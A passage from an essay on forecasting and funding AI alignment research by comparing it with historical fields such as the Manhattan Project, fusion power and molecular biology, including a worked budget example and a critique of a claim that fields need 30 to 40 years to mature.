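These results are encouraging but imprecise. The experts made about 60 forecasts with the procedure and about 100 without it. Even if we treat these forecasts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point improvement runs from about −2 to 30 points. The 60% group may also have had the conflicts with the clearest precedents. In the same line of research, students who acted out the conflicts reached the right answer 62% of the time, so analogy was not the best method.

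*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two business studies. In one, on private-equity investments, using a whole reference class of cases worked better than using a few that the decision maker knew well. In the other, on film revenue, weighting past films by their similarity to the new one produced better forecasts than standard regression models.

Lovallo describes the film study in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*. The researchers chose 40 earlier films by genre, actors and story. In return for a cinema ticket, people rated how similar each was to the new film, based on little more than a poster and a short description. The resulting forecasts were off by 25% on average. A studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by about 100%, and that he used one or at most two comparable films. He turned down Lovallo's help because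 he did not want evidence that he should have chosen different films.

Forecasting a research field is much harder than forecasting how a conflict will end or how a film will do. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* lists conflicts including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' strike and an employee resisting the downgrading of her job. Such disputes have a few possible outcomes and usually end fairly soon. Film studios release many films a year and learn quickly how each one did. But nobody has 40 completed fields like alignment to compare, and few people who fund alignment research have run a drug company or a weapons laboratory. The experiments support using more cases and rating their similarity systematically, but they don't show how accurate the resulting forecasts would be for alignment.

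### Advice from each field

The table gives the main advice that each comparison supports.

| Comparison | Where it matches alignment, and where it doesn't | Spread or concentrate? | Fund unfashionable work? | A solution in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic biomedicine | Close-knit groups confirm their own results, but it has thousands of separate subfields | Spread, with independent repeats | Yes, by recruiting outsiders | No direct evidence |
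| Drug development | Most candidates fail, but alignment has no equivalent of a clinical trial | Spread, then cut in stages | Yes, if it would fail for different reasons | Unlikely for one project, much likelier for many unrelated ones |
| Climate modelling | Modellers must judge methods before the outcome, but they have settled physics | Spread over model families, with common tests | Yes, for independence | Comparing methods is not enough |
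| Cryptography contests | An opponent looks for one flaw, but designs are exact and easier to attack | Spread designs, concentrate attacks | Yes, as a backup | About eight years to the first standards |
| Defending image models | The systems are similar, but alignment may not need to resist every attack | Spread over assumptions, not papers | Yes, when progress on the usual target stops | Poor after ten years |
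| Early molecular biology | Experiments are quick, but genes don't hide from tests | Concentrate on a field, spread methods | Yes, even wrong theories helped | About 30 years |
| String theory | Theory runs ahead of experiment, but alignment theory is tiny | Keep rival theories going | Yes, with dedicated money | Unknown after 40 years |
| Neural networks | A doubted idea may lack only a tool, but this one had no deadline | Spread cheaply | Yes, as long-term insurance | Decades |
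| Manhattan Project | It had money and a deadline, but also good evidence that a bomb was possible | Concentrate authority, spread methods | Yes, as cheap backups | Good if a known route can work |
| Fusion power | Researchers can't fully test a system before building it, but a late reactor is still useful | Avoid committing early to one design | Yes, protect money for rivals | Poor |
| War on Cancer | Basic knowledge was missing, but a late treatment still saves lives | Spread over prevention and treatment | Yes, though benefits may come late | Poor for a cure, better for partial gains |
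| Company laboratories | Researchers work close to the product, but AI companies face more competition than AT&T did | Use outside money to fill gaps | Yes, but mostly outside companies | Better for faults in current models |

Much of the apparent conflict between spreading effort and concentrating it comes from using the same words for different things. The following efforts all concentrated some things and spread others, and none relied on a single idea. General Groves and Oppenheimer worked with concentrated money and authority but pursued several methods. Weaver chose one field and funded many laboratories in it. The phage researchers agreed on seven viruses and studied them in many ways. NIST accepted 69 designs and then directed attackers towards a shrinking list.

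A funder can therefore give $160 million to one institute and still follow the advice from drug development, provided that the institute runs agendas with different assumptions and its director will drop the ones that fail. Sixteen small grants could go against that advice if all the recipients relied on the same assumption. The remaining disagreement is over relying on one director, who can move staff quickly, as Oppenheimer did, but whose mistakes can affect every agenda at once.

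The advice on unfashionable work also conflicts less than it seems. The history of neural networks is a reason to keep funding some doubted ideas, even though cold fusion is a reason to expect most of them to fail. A funder can act on both by spending about a million dollars a year on a doubted agenda, as CIFAR did, but not a hundred million. NIST's cuts are compatible with this too, because NIST was deciding which designs deserved more of the attackers' time, and the inventors of a rejected design could keep improving it.

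Forecasts of how long alignment will take to solve are harder to reconcile. We can explain why the atomic bomb was developed quickly and fusion power was not, but alignment has something in common with both.

### A budget decision with two sets of weights

Suppose a funder with $160 million can either speed up the search for a full solution to alignment or pay for partial protection, such as monitoring, in case no solution arrives. Assume the first option makes the whole field work 10% faster, and the second prevents 2.5% of the disasters that would happen without a solution. For simplicity, assume also that a disaster is certain if the deadline passes with neither a solution nor effective protection.

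The funder compares alignment with three fields. For each, it assumes that half of all similar efforts would succeed within the time that field took. The atomic bomb took 6.5 years, counting from the discovery of fission, and molecular biology took 33 years, from the start of Weaver's programme to the genetic code. For fusion power it uses 75 years, which is generous because nobody has built a fusion power station yet. The simple timing model then gives the chances below.

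The funder could weight these fields by how closely their task or their working conditions resemble alignment's. Alignment's task looks most like that of fusion, because researchers can't fully test the system they care about, and least like that of the bomb, because they have no agreed design. But its working conditions look most like the bomb's, with plenty of money and a deadline. Molecular biology gets a weight of 40% either way, for its lack of an agreed theory when the funder weights by task and for its quick experiments when the funder weights by working conditions.

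| Comparison | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Weight by task | Weight by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 27% | 66% | 10% | 50% |
| Molecular biology | 6% | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| Fusion power | 3% | 9% | 50% | 10% |

The next table shows the weighted chance of a solution without the grant, and how many percentage points each option adds to the chance of avoiding disaster.

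| Weights and deadline | Chance of a solution without the grant | Gain from faster search | Gain from partial protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task, 3 years | 7% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| By task, 10 years | 19% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| By conditions, 3 years | 16% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| By conditions, 10 years | 41% | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With three years left, partial protection is the better thing to fund under either set of weights. With ten years left, a funder who thinks alignment is mostly like fusion should still fund partial protection, but one who thinks it is mostly like the bomb should fund the search.

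That second choice depends almost entirely on the comparison with the atomic bomb. If the funder drops the bomb and rescales the other two weights by conditions, the chance of a solution falls from 16% to 5% within three years and from 41% to 17% within ten. Partial protection is then better at both deadlines. A funder inclined to pay for the search should therefore spend most of its time checking whether the comparison with the bomb is sound, rather than adjusting the other weights.

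Some decisions depend on the deadline but not on the weights. Suppose the funder could instead train new researchers, who would make the field 25% faster from the start of the sixth year. With a three-year deadline, this achieves nothing. With a ten-year deadline, it adds 1.25 years' worth of work, while the faster search, which makes the field 10% faster throughout, adds only one. More work raises the chance of success in all three comparisons, so training is then the better choice under any weights.

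All three comparisons also support the advice not to rely on a single method, so that advice holds however the comparisons are weighted. The bomb project needed its backup, molecular biologists corrected each other using different techniques, and American fusion officials cut a major alternative to the tokamak when funding was short.

The gains of 10% and 2.5% are invented, and other values would move the point at which the best choice changes. The example also leaves out AI labour. If AI doubled the speed of all alignment research, then with weights by conditions and three years left, the search would add 2.1 points and protection 1.8, so the search would become the better choice. With weights by task, protection would still be better.

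### Do new fields need 30 to 40 years?

A commenter on an effective altruism forum claimed that major, intellectually demanding fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years to mature. The commenter said that the first generation follows the founders' ideas and that serious criticism takes another 20 or 30 years. The commenter estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old and concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35 years. However, subtracting the field's age from 30 to 40 years leaves 15 to 30 years.

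The claim came without a list of fields, so we can test it on the cases already discussed. Molecular biology took 33 years, which fits. The atomic bomb took far less time, though it built on mature physics. Neural networks took more than 50 years to get from the perceptron to AlexNet, and fusion researchers and string theorists have worked for more than 40 years without reaching their goals. Only one of the five cases falls between 30 and 40 years. They are not a random sample, and someone else might choose different start and end dates, but they give no reason to treat that range as a rule.

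The proposed cause can be tested separately. Outsiders published more papers in biomedical subfields after a star scientist died, which is some evidence that founders can hold back newcomers. But mechanistic interpretability is much less than 20 years old, and people inside the field have already criticised it strongly. Criticism in alignment may therefore be coming sooner than the commenter expected, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a better idea.

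A field can also be useful before it matures, as cancer research was when it linked smoking to lung cancer. The commenter may be right that a settled science of alignment is decades away, but researchers could still find something before then that prevents a disaster.

### Ways to handle conflicting comparisons

Using several classes is the easiest improvement. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends this because every class depends on some model of the world. If the classes agree, the choice between them doesn't matter much, and if they disagree, the forecaster learns how uncertain the answer is. But an average can hide which comparison most affects the answer, as in the budget example, where most of the optimism came from one wartime project. The essay's writer says in the discussion below it that averaging several models usually beats relying on one, but that working out what each model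 shows is better still. A funder should at least recalculate the forecast with each comparison left out in turn.

Another safeguard is to choose the cases before seeing their outcomes. Lovallo advises a company to get everyone, including the most senior decision maker, to agree on the cases first. This is difficult with famous episodes, because everyone already knows that Apollo succeeded and that fusion is late. A funder could instead write down which features matter, then ask a historian who doesn't know about the proposed grant to find lesser-known programmes that have them. Yudkowsky warned in 2005 that each item on a list of criteria gives people another chance to fool themselves. He may be right, but other people can examine a written list and object to it.

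Weighting cases by similarity worked for films, where the raters had no stake in the result, but executives often have one. *Similarity Judgments in Strategy Formulation* (Farjoun and Lai, 1997) reviewed psychological research showing that decision makers' judgements of similarity are subject to bias. People applying to run a Manhattan Project for alignment should therefore not be the ones who rate how closely alignment resembles the original. Even honest raters need to know what the comparison is for, because alignment can resemble the Manhattan Project in its deadline and fusion power in how hard it is to test.

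Finally, a funder can set the analogies aside and argue directly about causes, as Yudkowsky prefers. This works best when the mechanism is clear. A funder can see without a historical precedent that two agendas with the same false assumption will both fail, or that students who finish their training in five years can't help with a three-year deadline. Direct argument works less well for predicting when work will be finished. In one of the studies Yudkowsky cites, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early. An alignment team with a detailed plan could easily make the same mistake, so a funder should ask how late the team's earlier projects were before believing its timetable.
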